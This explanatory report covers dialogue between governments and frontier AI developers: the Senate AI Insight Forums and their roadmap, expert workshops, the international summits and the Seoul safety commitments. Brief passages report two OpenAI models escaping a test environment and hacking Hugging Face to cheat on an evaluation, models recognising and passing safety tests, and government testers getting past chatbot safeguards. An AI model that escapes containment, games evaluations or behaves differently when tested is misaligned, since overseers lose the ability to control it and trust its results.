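# Industry–government dialogue on frontier AI risk: what convenings and advocacy achieve for regulation

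## Why do governments and frontier AI developers need to talk?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in use at the time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI systems did one job. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the leading models. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. Since that year, officials and developers have met repeatedly to discuss what the models might do and what rules, if any, should apply to them.

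Which models count as "frontier" changes as the technology improves. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, applies the term to a model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year (*Our mission*). Legislators need a threshold stable enough to enforce, and several have based theirs on the amount of computing used in training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the European Union's threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and the one in California and New York at 10^26, ten times higher, so a model can count as frontier in the EU but not in those states. Training thresholds also miss improvements that developers make by using more computing on each answer after training ends.

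### The risks under discussion

Of the severe risks, cyberattack has the most evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. Nobody knows how much of an obstacle obtaining the materials would still be for that novice.

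Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for this. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, OpenAI has since acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The incident was far from a permanent loss of control, but it makes the risk harder to dismiss as speculation.

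### Who takes part

The government side includes ministries, legislators and AI safety institutes, which test frontier models and advise on their risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Academics supply research and advice. Advocacy groups, funded by industry, philanthropy or members, campaign for particular policies. These groups overlap. The outside reviewers of Bengio's report included campaign groups, research institutes, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, although the writing team kept full discretion over the text.

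The trade body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, but the Forum's *Membership* page does not list xAI. Member firms fund the Forum, and their representatives sit on its board. It works on best practices and safety research, and says it does not lobby.

The Frontier Model Forum's third mandate is to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information about safety. In its founding statement, the Forum promised to consult governments and civil society on how to collaborate. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information on weaknesses in their models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. But the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a pilot among the six companies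 and treats sharing with governments as something still to "explore". The Forum credits the first year with concrete safety improvements but does not name any. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that members also use the Forum to catch Chinese competitors who train cheaper models on the outputs of American ones. The companies present this as a security matter, but it also protects their revenue.

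### What only the developer knows

Developers know more about their systems than officials do, a gap called information asymmetry. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in 2026 that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that malicious hackers could use it to attack critical computer networks. Before the model's release, officials trying to discover this independently would have had no product to test and no customers to ask. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", so by Sacks's account the government found out because Amodei chose to tell it.

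Mythos is one case of a general pattern in which developers keep much of what they know about a model to themselves, including its training data, the safety problems that came up during development and its scores on internal tests. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping attackers out. Companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a system used only by employees produces none of the public signals that a product on the market does, such as user complaints, press coverage and outside research.

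An official who lacks this information can easily write a bad rule, such as a threshold so low that it burdens harmless models or so high that it misses dangerous ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that, in the worst case, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, with legal protection for whistleblowers. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem, because oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. Their example is a US federal bill that would let officials demand code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but only if they already knew which company to ask. Other industries solved this problem long ago. Nuclear plants have federal inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results before and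 during testing.

Governments have reasons not to rely solely on what developers say about their models' risks. Developers lose money when a release is delayed, and employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that they feared their leaders would put profit before safety, IBTimes UK reports. Developers also have an interest in issuing warnings, since calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Even honest developers can be wrong. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a model may pass a safety test because it recognised the test. When the US Government Accountability Office secretly tested four popular chatbots, it got past the safeguards on every one, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Investigators could do this because the products were on sale, but they would need the company to give them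 access to an unreleased model.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that disclosure can remove secrecy but does not address the widening gap between what AI systems can do and what their overseers can assess. Limited funding contributes to that gap. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

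Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, agrees that legislators and agencies can't gather the information they would need to regulate a fast-moving technology well. But he concludes that they should mostly refrain from AI-specific law and leave harms to the general law of fraud, injury and contract, which courts can adapt case by case. This approach depends on whether the harm can wait for a court. Damages are a reasonable remedy for a defamatory chatbot answer but a poor one for an engineered epidemic, and the argument for talking before release rests mostly on harms like the epidemic.

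### What each side wants

Officials want warning of risks, enough technical help to understand them, and a way to act without waiting years for a statute. At a July 2023 roundtable that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held with Google DeepMind, several participants said the existing arrangement might leave industry with too much of the responsibility for managing risk. The roundtable's summary called on governments to build enough expertise of their own to design and run tests, regardless of what outside auditors could add. National advantage is also a motive. By September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them, on the grounds that "they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

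Developers want to know in advance what will stand in the way of releasing their models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before the most advanced models go public. Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers whom the administration had approved, and said that this should not become "the long-term default". In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a newsletter on AI policy, Hashim welcomed the government's willingness to act but complained that it had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. The lack of a standard gives companies like OpenAI good reason to help write one.

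It also has reason to prefer a standard that the industry runs. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modeled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set it up without government oversight.

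### Kinds of contact, and what can go wrong

The term "dialogue" covers several activities. A convening is a meeting, or a series of them, that brings officials and developers together on a set agenda. In a consultation, a government that is already preparing a rule or policy asks outsiders to comment on it. In lobbying, a company or its agent approaches officials to get a particular decision. Advocacy is the broader effort to move opinion towards a policy, through the press and the public as much as through officials. One company can take part in all four in the same month, and may send the same employee to each.

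A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to a government, which no law enforces. A binding rule is a duty in law or regulation with a penalty for breach. A developer might choose to brief an agency informally about a worrying test result, and might also be required by a rule to notify an authority of a defined incident. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will hold back if the informal briefing can trigger the formal duty. The warning is plausible, but it comes from the companies that would have to report.

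Close contact risks regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. The economist George Stigler, whom Dickinson quotes, held in 1971 that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The usual explanation is that a rule's benefits go to a few firms, which will fight for them, while its costs are spread over millions of people who barely notice. Capture can happen without bribery, since officials who depend on developers for facts may also adopt their sense of what is reasonable.

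To frame an issue is to present it so that certain causes, risks and remedies seem the natural ones. Calling AI a "cyber weapon" suggests export controls and security clearances, while calling it a "product" suggests safety standards and refunds. Governments also frame AI through the terms they choose. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate. In 2025, the Commerce Department recast the AI Safety Institute, the American testing body, and removed "safety" from its name. NIST (2025) described the renamed body as industry's main point of contact for testing "commercial AI systems". The page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses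 almost the same description, but now refers to "SI systems".

### Judging what a meeting achieved

Organisers tend to announce success on the day. A fairer test is to ask how far up a ladder of outcomes the talk got:

1. Information passed on. An official learns something that she did not know and could not have looked up.
2. Shared vocabulary. Both sides mean the same thing by "incident" or "frontier model". This sounds trivial until a reporting duty depends on it.
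3. A public promise, specific enough that an outsider could later catch the company breaking it.
4. A new institution. Its budget, staff and access to models are a better guide than its launch.
5. The text of a law, with a duty and a penalty.
6. Changed company conduct: a test that the company would have skipped, a safeguard it would have left out, a release it holds back.

The rungs are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, but events don't always follow that order. A legislature can pass a law that doesn't change what companies do. Between April and June 2026, the American government went from a warning about Mythos to restricted releases by two companies without Congress passing a statute.

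That episode also shows how hard it is to credit a meeting with an outcome, because doing so requires knowing what would have happened without the meeting (the counterfactual problem). OpenAI said that it restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, which is better evidence than usually exists, but this does not explain why the administration asked. Perhaps it asked because of what Amodei had said in April, or perhaps any model with such abilities would have alarmed officials as soon as they saw it in use. Hashim thought a de facto licensing regime was inevitable. If he was right, the April conversation affected little besides the timing. OpenAI had also just watched the Commerce Department force Anthropic to take two models offline, so it may have complied more because of pressure than because of dialogue.

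Researchers can find some evidence of whether dialogue changed a rule or a company's conduct. They can compare a draft from before a consultation with the final text. They can also compare a company's conduct before and after it made a promise, or compare it with a competitor that made none, though companies choose which promises to sign and the willing ones may have been more careful all along. A promise is stronger evidence when it goes against the company's commercial interest. Influence is hardest to trace when it prevents something. If lobbyists persuade a legislator not to introduce a bill, there is no text to compare and often no public record that anyone considered one.

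## What forms do the meetings take?

A meeting's format strongly affects how much evidence it leaves. Apart from the international summits, officials and developers mostly meet in five ways.

| Format | Who picks the guests | Who chairs | Record | Document | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private meeting with a head of government | The leader's staff | The leader or a senior aide | Internal notes, if any | A press statement, sometimes a list of company promises | Companies that made a promise, though no law compels them |
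| Closed legislative forum | The legislators who host it | The same legislators | Guest list and written statements | A policy report | Committees, if they choose |
| Expert workshop | The host organisation | The host | Notes or a transcript without names | A summary that guests do not formally endorse | Nobody |
| Multi-stakeholder roundtable | The organiser, by sector | Panel moderators | Public sessions, sometimes with closed ones alongside | A synthesis report or press coverage | Nobody |
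| Standing information-sharing channel | The members, through their rules | The channel's staff | Each report that a member files | Alerts to members | Members, under their agreement |

The simplest form is a private meeting between companies and a president or prime minister, which either side may request. The leader's staff set the guest list and agenda, and any notes officials take usually stay inside the government. If the two sides agree on something, the companies may announce it as a set of promises, as several did for the Biden White House in 2023. Only this format lets the leader act on the conversation the same day.

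A drawback of private meetings is that outsiders rarely learn what persuaded whom. For example, the public account of Amodei's visit to Washington in April 2026 comes from Sacks's recollection. One participant's memory is often the best record available. Legislative leaders hold private meetings too. Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver’s Seat* (2024) notes that Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, met Elon Musk to discuss AI regulation in April 2023. Five months later, Musk was a guest at the opening session of Schumer's forums on the subject.

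### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Schumer announced the "AI Insight Forums" in June 2023, arguing that committee hearings alone were not enough for a technology moving this fast. He ran them with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich. The four, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, said the forums were also needed because AI did not fit within any single committee's remit. They held three briefings for senators that summer, one of them classified, and then nine forums between September and December.

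The hosts invited the guests and acted as moderators. According to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023), the opening session was planned to last at least six hours, with guided questions from the four hosts. Other senators would not be allowed to make remarks or question the speakers. VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door* reported that the organisers excluded the press and the public but promised a readout afterwards. Schumer's office posted guests' written statements online, for example in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The main source for the conversation itself is Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), which draws on interviews with attendees. The guest numbers below come from its lists.

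| Date (2023) | Subject | Guests | A matter that guests argued over or pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening session | 22 | Whether to create an AI agency or rely on existing bodies such as NIST |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | How much regulation is reasonable |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | Union bargaining rights over AI at work |
| 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | Facial recognition |
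| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Watermarks on AI-generated content |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Whether the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts covers generative AI |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | A federal right in one's own voice and likeness |
| 6 December | Extreme risks | 17 | Whether human-level AI should be the main worry |
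| 6 December | National security | 21 | Public spending on military AI |

These add up to 165, the figure Fortune (2023) gives, but the total counts some people more than once. Alex Karp of Palantir and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, each attended both the opening session and the one on national security. The hosts' list has 31 names for the opening session because nine organisations appear on it twice. Schumer had asked guests who would miss the afternoon to have a senior deputy present.

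By Miller's count, 44 of the 108 guests at the first six forums came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (which included unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities. The mix was fairly even overall but varied a lot between sessions. About 60% of the guests at the opening session were public figures from well-known technology companies. The 21 guests at the session on national security came mostly from the technology and defence industries, but included two civil society groups and one union.

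The balance of speakers mattered most when senators were present, and most senators came only to the opening session. More than 65 attended that one, where technology companies dominated the panel. The later panels were more varied but drew far fewer senators. VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed-door Senate AI meeting was encouraging* put the number at the October session at around 20, with 60 staff. At the session on extreme risks, the one closest to frontier AI, Miller lists two senators besides the hosts.

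In September, Schumer asked the guests whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. Nobody proposed or made voluntary commitments. Some senators worried that the exercise would achieve nothing, but Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, said that she had expected "a nothingburger" and had learned a lot. Informing senators is the most modest result such a meeting can have, and it was probably the main benefit for most of those who attended.

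The December session on extreme risks brought together Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and several investors and sceptics. Schumer opened by giving each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, and a matching "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of such a catastrophe, gave a p(doom) in double digits. Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that the risk depended on what people decided to do about it. He added that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. This is the impression of one participant with a firm position of his own, but such detail would have been useful on the record.

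### What became of the roadmap

After the last forums, Rounds said that the hosts were considering "five or six" bills but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Schumer had promised legislation within months. In May 2024, the hosts instead published a 31-page roadmap for the Senate's committees, which were not obliged to follow it. Most of its recommendations are for a committee to "consider", "explore" or "review" something.

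The roadmap is most specific about funding. It calls for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, a figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired. It also supports a comprehensive federal privacy law and funding for the AI Safety Institute. On frontier AI, it encourages companies to test their systems and not to release any that fail industry standards. It calls on committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release, to define artificial general intelligence and estimate its risks, and to decide when a powerful system should face export controls or even be classified. A legislator could have drafted a frontier AI bill from this list, but the roadmap leaves open the questions that would be disputed: which models the bill would cover, which tests it would require, who would judge the results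 and what would happen to a company that failed.

Technology companies welcomed the Senate AI roadmap's light-touch approach to regulation and its promise of federal spending, Roll Call reported in *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). Civil society groups were much less pleased. The American Civil Liberties Union, whose staff had taken part in the forums, complained in a 2024 statement that groups had supplied "mountains of evidence" on civil rights but the roadmap barely acknowledged the risks.

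According to EPIC (2024), the privacy group EPIC and 52 other organisations and advocates released a shadow report five days after the roadmap appeared. Friends of the Earth also published the report, which covers eleven areas for legislation, including immigration, labour, competition and climate, and links to 206 sources. The coalition chose not to analyse the roadmap in depth because it considered the process behind the roadmap beyond repair. It calculated that 41% of forum participants had ties to the technology industry. It also accused Schumer, who controlled the Senate's calendar, of using up a year in which Congress could have acted on existing bills.

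Some of the shadow report's charges are overstated. It says that the conversation left out AI's effects on the environment, but Miller lists environmental risks among the topics of the fourth forum, and the roadmap has two items on energy use. The charge of delay is harder to answer, because by May 2024 Schumer had brought no AI bill from the process to the floor. However, the shadow report offers no evidence that a divided Congress would have passed one without the forums.

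Two later statutes match items in the roadmap. The working group had supported considering legislation on intimate images shared without consent and other harmful deepfakes. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's complaint. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), the first conviction came in April 2026. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the Act. Klobuchar had attended several forums, but she was writing bills on deepfakes before they began, and in its account of the Act the committee credits the First Lady's support rather than the roadmap.

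The other match is in the annual defence act for 2026. Section 1535 created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon, which must assess where AI is heading, including what adversaries are doing, and report to Congress by January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Lawfare says the committee's remit includes artificial general intelligence. This resembles what the roadmap called for, but it is confined to one department. Putting the measure in the defence act probably mattered more than the roadmap did. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, note that the defence act is one of the few bills Congress must pass every year, and that the 2026 act included nearly two dozen provisions on AI.

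Other items have stalled. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed that as of August 2026 the NO FAKES Act and a bill against deceptive AI-generated election material had only been introduced. The NO FAKES Act would create the right in voice and likeness that the actors' union had argued for at the seventh forum. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, had passed only the Senate.

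Neither statute requires developers to test a frontier model before release. The closest measure to the roadmap's item on pre-release evaluation is the voluntary review in Trump's June 2026 order, which came two years after the roadmap, under a different administration and after the alarm over Mythos.

### Workshops and roundtables

An expert workshop starts with a narrower question. A host, usually a research centre, an agency or a company, invites people who know the subject. They often talk under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what they heard but not reveal who said it. The host then writes a summary, normally with a note that the participants have not endorsed all of it.

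In July 2023, CSET and Google DeepMind held an online roundtable, one of a series that DeepMind organised to gather views on AI. Participants discussed tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself or carry out a cyberattack. They thought such tests were a productive first step but could at best give an early indication of some risks. The summary sorted policy options into three groups: making risks visible to government, defining best practice, and rewarding or enforcing good conduct. One suggestion, which would suit DeepMind, was to reduce the liability of companies that disclose test results responsibly. But the summary also raised the possibility of requiring companies to test their models and report dangerous capabilities, which would place a burden on DeepMind.

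The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, held a session at the Paris summit in February 2025 on thresholds, the points at which early warnings should lead somebody to act. Participants came from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, two organisations that assess AI risks, and the EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises the discussion. American aviation regulators require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants thought such a figure would be hard to set for frontier AI, because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have little accident history. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when that industry began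 to discuss thresholds.

Participants agreed more on which risks to measure. Developers' safety frameworks already concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattack, and on models acting autonomously. Participants warned that this shared focus could be groupthink, and that setting a threshold requires a value judgement about how safe is safe enough, even when the threshold is a number. They left open what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

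The Athens Roundtable met in London on 4 December 2025, under the auspices of the Greek president. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, organised it for more than 140 people, with plenaries in the morning and closed sessions in the afternoon. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports on a closed session of 36 experts from 12 countries, including staff of AI safety institutes, frontier AI companies, the OECD and UNESCO. The organisers applied a non-attribution rule but also transcribed the discussion, removed the names and analysed the text with software. They present the results as ideas that gathered notable support, not as a consensus.

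The experts could not agree on what counts as an "AI incident". Some definitions cover only proven damage, while others include near misses. Some exclude deliberate misuse of a system that worked as intended, such as a deepfake used for fraud. It was also unclear whether slow, diffuse harms such as mass job loss could count. The session recommended a broad legal definition with graded duties, under which companies would have to report severe incidents but could choose whether to report near misses. The Future Society also reports that incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, and that plans for responding to them have largely not been put into practice.

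A smaller workshop in Singapore in December 2024 had looked at the same problem from the companies' side. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, ran it with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation for just over 20 specialists from more than six countries. Their readout warns that harsh penalties for reporting an incident may lead companies to keep quiet, and suggests rewards such as certification alongside penalties for failing to report. It also calls formal testing standards premature. The idea that a company should be better off for disclosing a problem than for hiding it came up in Singapore, in London and at the CSET roundtable. Developers attended at least two of the three meetings and have an obvious stake in that conclusion, which weakens the agreement as evidence.

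There is no known documented link between any of these four workshops and a later law or official decision. A link would be hard to prove because the same proposals were circulating widely. California's SB 53, for instance, pairs incident reporting with whistleblower protection, much as the London participants recommended, but it became law before they met. The most likely route into policy is through the EU AI Office, which attended the Paris session and had its own rules to apply, though its attendance shows only that its staff heard the arguments. The links that can be traced are to earlier OECD work. The London session built on an OECD expert workshop held in Paris three weeks earlier, and the Paris session on thresholds followed an OECD survey of experts.

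Organisers of multi-stakeholder roundtables invite people to represent a sector rather than for their knowledge of one question, and more of the event is public. AI Safety Connect, which met during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, had ministers from Finland and Singapore, scientists, non-profits and companies on its programme. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* describes speeches and panels rather than negotiation. Such events can introduce people who would not otherwise meet, but they are organised by a small group of people. The founders of AI Safety Connect, for example, also co-founded The Future Society. An idea that appears at several of these events may therefore have come from the same few people each time.

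### Channels that stay open

A standing channel is meant to deal with dangerous flaws that turn up after these meetings end. The usual American model is the Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, which banks and electricity companies have used for years. A member that spots an attack reports it to the centre. Staff check the report, remove details that would identify the member, and send a warning to the other members and, where the rules allow, to the government.

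The Senate roadmap asked committees to explore whether AI needs a centre of this kind as an interface between companies and the federal government. The Frontier Model Forum's pilot fills part of this role for its six member companies, but does not yet serve officials. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told the AI Safety Connect meeting that it also consults those companies to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk, chiefly in biology and cybersecurity.

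### The argument over closed doors

The senators said they closed the meetings to allow an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts could challenge each other. Miller's sources supported this, saying that guests could speak more freely than at a hearing. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation expected a fight over open-source models and was surprised not to find one. Young was surprised at how little disagreement there was over the role of government.

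Warren, who attended the opening session, called closed meetings for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. Critics also objected on practical grounds that nobody outside a closed meeting knows what an executive said, so senators cannot later confront the executive with those statements and rival experts cannot check them, as they can after a public hearing. The published statements also could not show how speaking time was divided. At the fourth forum, several people in the room told Miller, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI got a notable amount of airtime. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, did not get another turn to respond to financial firms' claims about the benefits of AI.

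The argument that privacy encourages candour is weak for a meeting like the one in September 2023. An executive speaking in front of 65 senators and several competitors has to assume that his words will leak, so he will say little that he would not say in public. The unanimous show of hands is consistent with this, because agreeing that government has some role in regulation commits a company to nothing. Privacy did not seem to move anyone from their public position in December either, if Russell was right about who answered zero.

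Confidentiality does more good in a small technical meeting. An engineer who describes how a safeguard failed might help an attacker, embarrass an employer or invite a lawsuit, and so will keep quiet unless the meeting is closed. Confidentiality also conceals less influence there, because the participants aren't deciding how to spend $32 billion a year.

Organisers can also keep names confidential while publishing what was said. The Athens session published a detailed account of its arguments, including those the participants could not resolve, without attributing any of them. The Senate named its guests and published their prepared statements, but not their discussion. Miller used the guest lists to count the industry's seats, and critics used the result. But readers of the roadmap can't tell which recommendations guests had asked for or opposed, or what the senators heard and left out.

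## What did the international AI summits produce?

Governments endorsed a public declaration at each of the four international AI summits held since 2023. None of the declarations is legally binding. The first two summits also produced agreements with the companies that attended, which committed their signatories to more than the declarations did.

| Summit | Main government text | Who endorsed it | Who stayed out |
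|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | No country that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and the EU | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 to 91 countries and organisations, depending on the count | No major AI power |

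### Bletchley Park and testing before release

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. They spent the first day in roundtables on the risks of frontier AI and who should deal with them. On the second, a smaller group of political leaders, developers and civil society representatives met to agree on next steps.

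In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that the companies building them have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The declaration imposes no duties on those companies, but both China and the United States endorsed it, so the two leading AI powers at least accepted the same description of the problem.

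The agreement on testing was narrower and more practical. Until then, developers had decided whether any outsider would see a model before its release. On 2 November, ten countries and the EU, but not China, reached an understanding with companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Governments would build their own capacity to evaluate models, "depending on their circumstances", and companies would support independent testing of the next versions of their models. The UK Government described this as state-led testing before release, and companies at the summit promised to give its new AI Safety Institute access for that testing.

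The understanding did not specify which models it covered, how long testers would have, or whether they could examine a model with its safeguards switched off. It also gave no government the power to delay a release if the results were bad. A company could honour the understanding by giving testers a few days of limited access, or abandon it without breaking a law.

Participants discussed stronger measures but left them for later summits. Some suggested "gates" that would require developers to prove a model safe before deploying it. Others wanted governments to start testing models early in training. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need to be backed by law.

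Civil society groups objected to the guest list and the agenda. Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress helped to organise the letter. The signatories argued that a few large technology companies would dominate a closed meeting about speculative risks, while workers and communities already affected by AI had been shut out.

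The complaint of exclusion was somewhat overstated, since the guest list included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, two research groups that often criticise the industry. Participants also argued about current problems with bias, inequality and elections, but the agreement with companies concerned only frontier models, as the critics had predicted.

### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Most meetings took place online, according to a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The leaders' declaration came with an annex on safety science (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), and ministers agreed a separate statement the next day. *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) lists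 OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind among the companies that attended.

The companies made their promises in a document of their own, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen signed at first, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. The British government had added more names by February 2025, according to the update log on UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which severe risks it tests for and how it responds to them, before the next summit in France. Eight clauses set out what the companies would do:

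1. Assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should take account of outside evaluations where appropriate, including any by the company's home government.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The company should explain how it chose them, give examples, and monitor how close its models come.
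3. Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights from theft.
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in its ability to do all of the above.
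6. Assign people, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company.
7. Publish how it is carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as its home government.
8. Explain what part, if any, outsiders play in judging its risks, its framework and whether it follows that framework.

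Clause 4 is the boldest, because a company that kept to it might have to abandon a product worth billions. But the company itself chooses the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so it could satisfy the clause by setting a threshold that none of its models will reach. Outsiders can much more easily check the promise to publish a framework by a certain date, and some signatories missed that date.

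Governments could have closed this gap by agreeing on thresholds themselves. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers at Seoul said that 27 nations would develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and would work on proposals over the following months.

### From safety to investment

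France called the third meeting the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google attended. The organisers chose five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety was now part of the trust theme. The organisers wanted the summit to address access to AI, its energy use and its concentration in a few companies, issues that concern many countries that will never train a frontier model. President Macron also wanted to show that Europe could compete, and announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

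About sixty countries, including China and India, endorsed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Britain, which had started the summit series to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

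Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and urged governments to move faster. Anthropic benefits from being seen as the careful developer, but his criticism was reasonable. The Paris statement contained no thresholds for severe risk, although ministers had agreed at Seoul to develop them. Discussion of thresholds continued mainly in an expert session that the British institute and the OECD ran alongside the summit.

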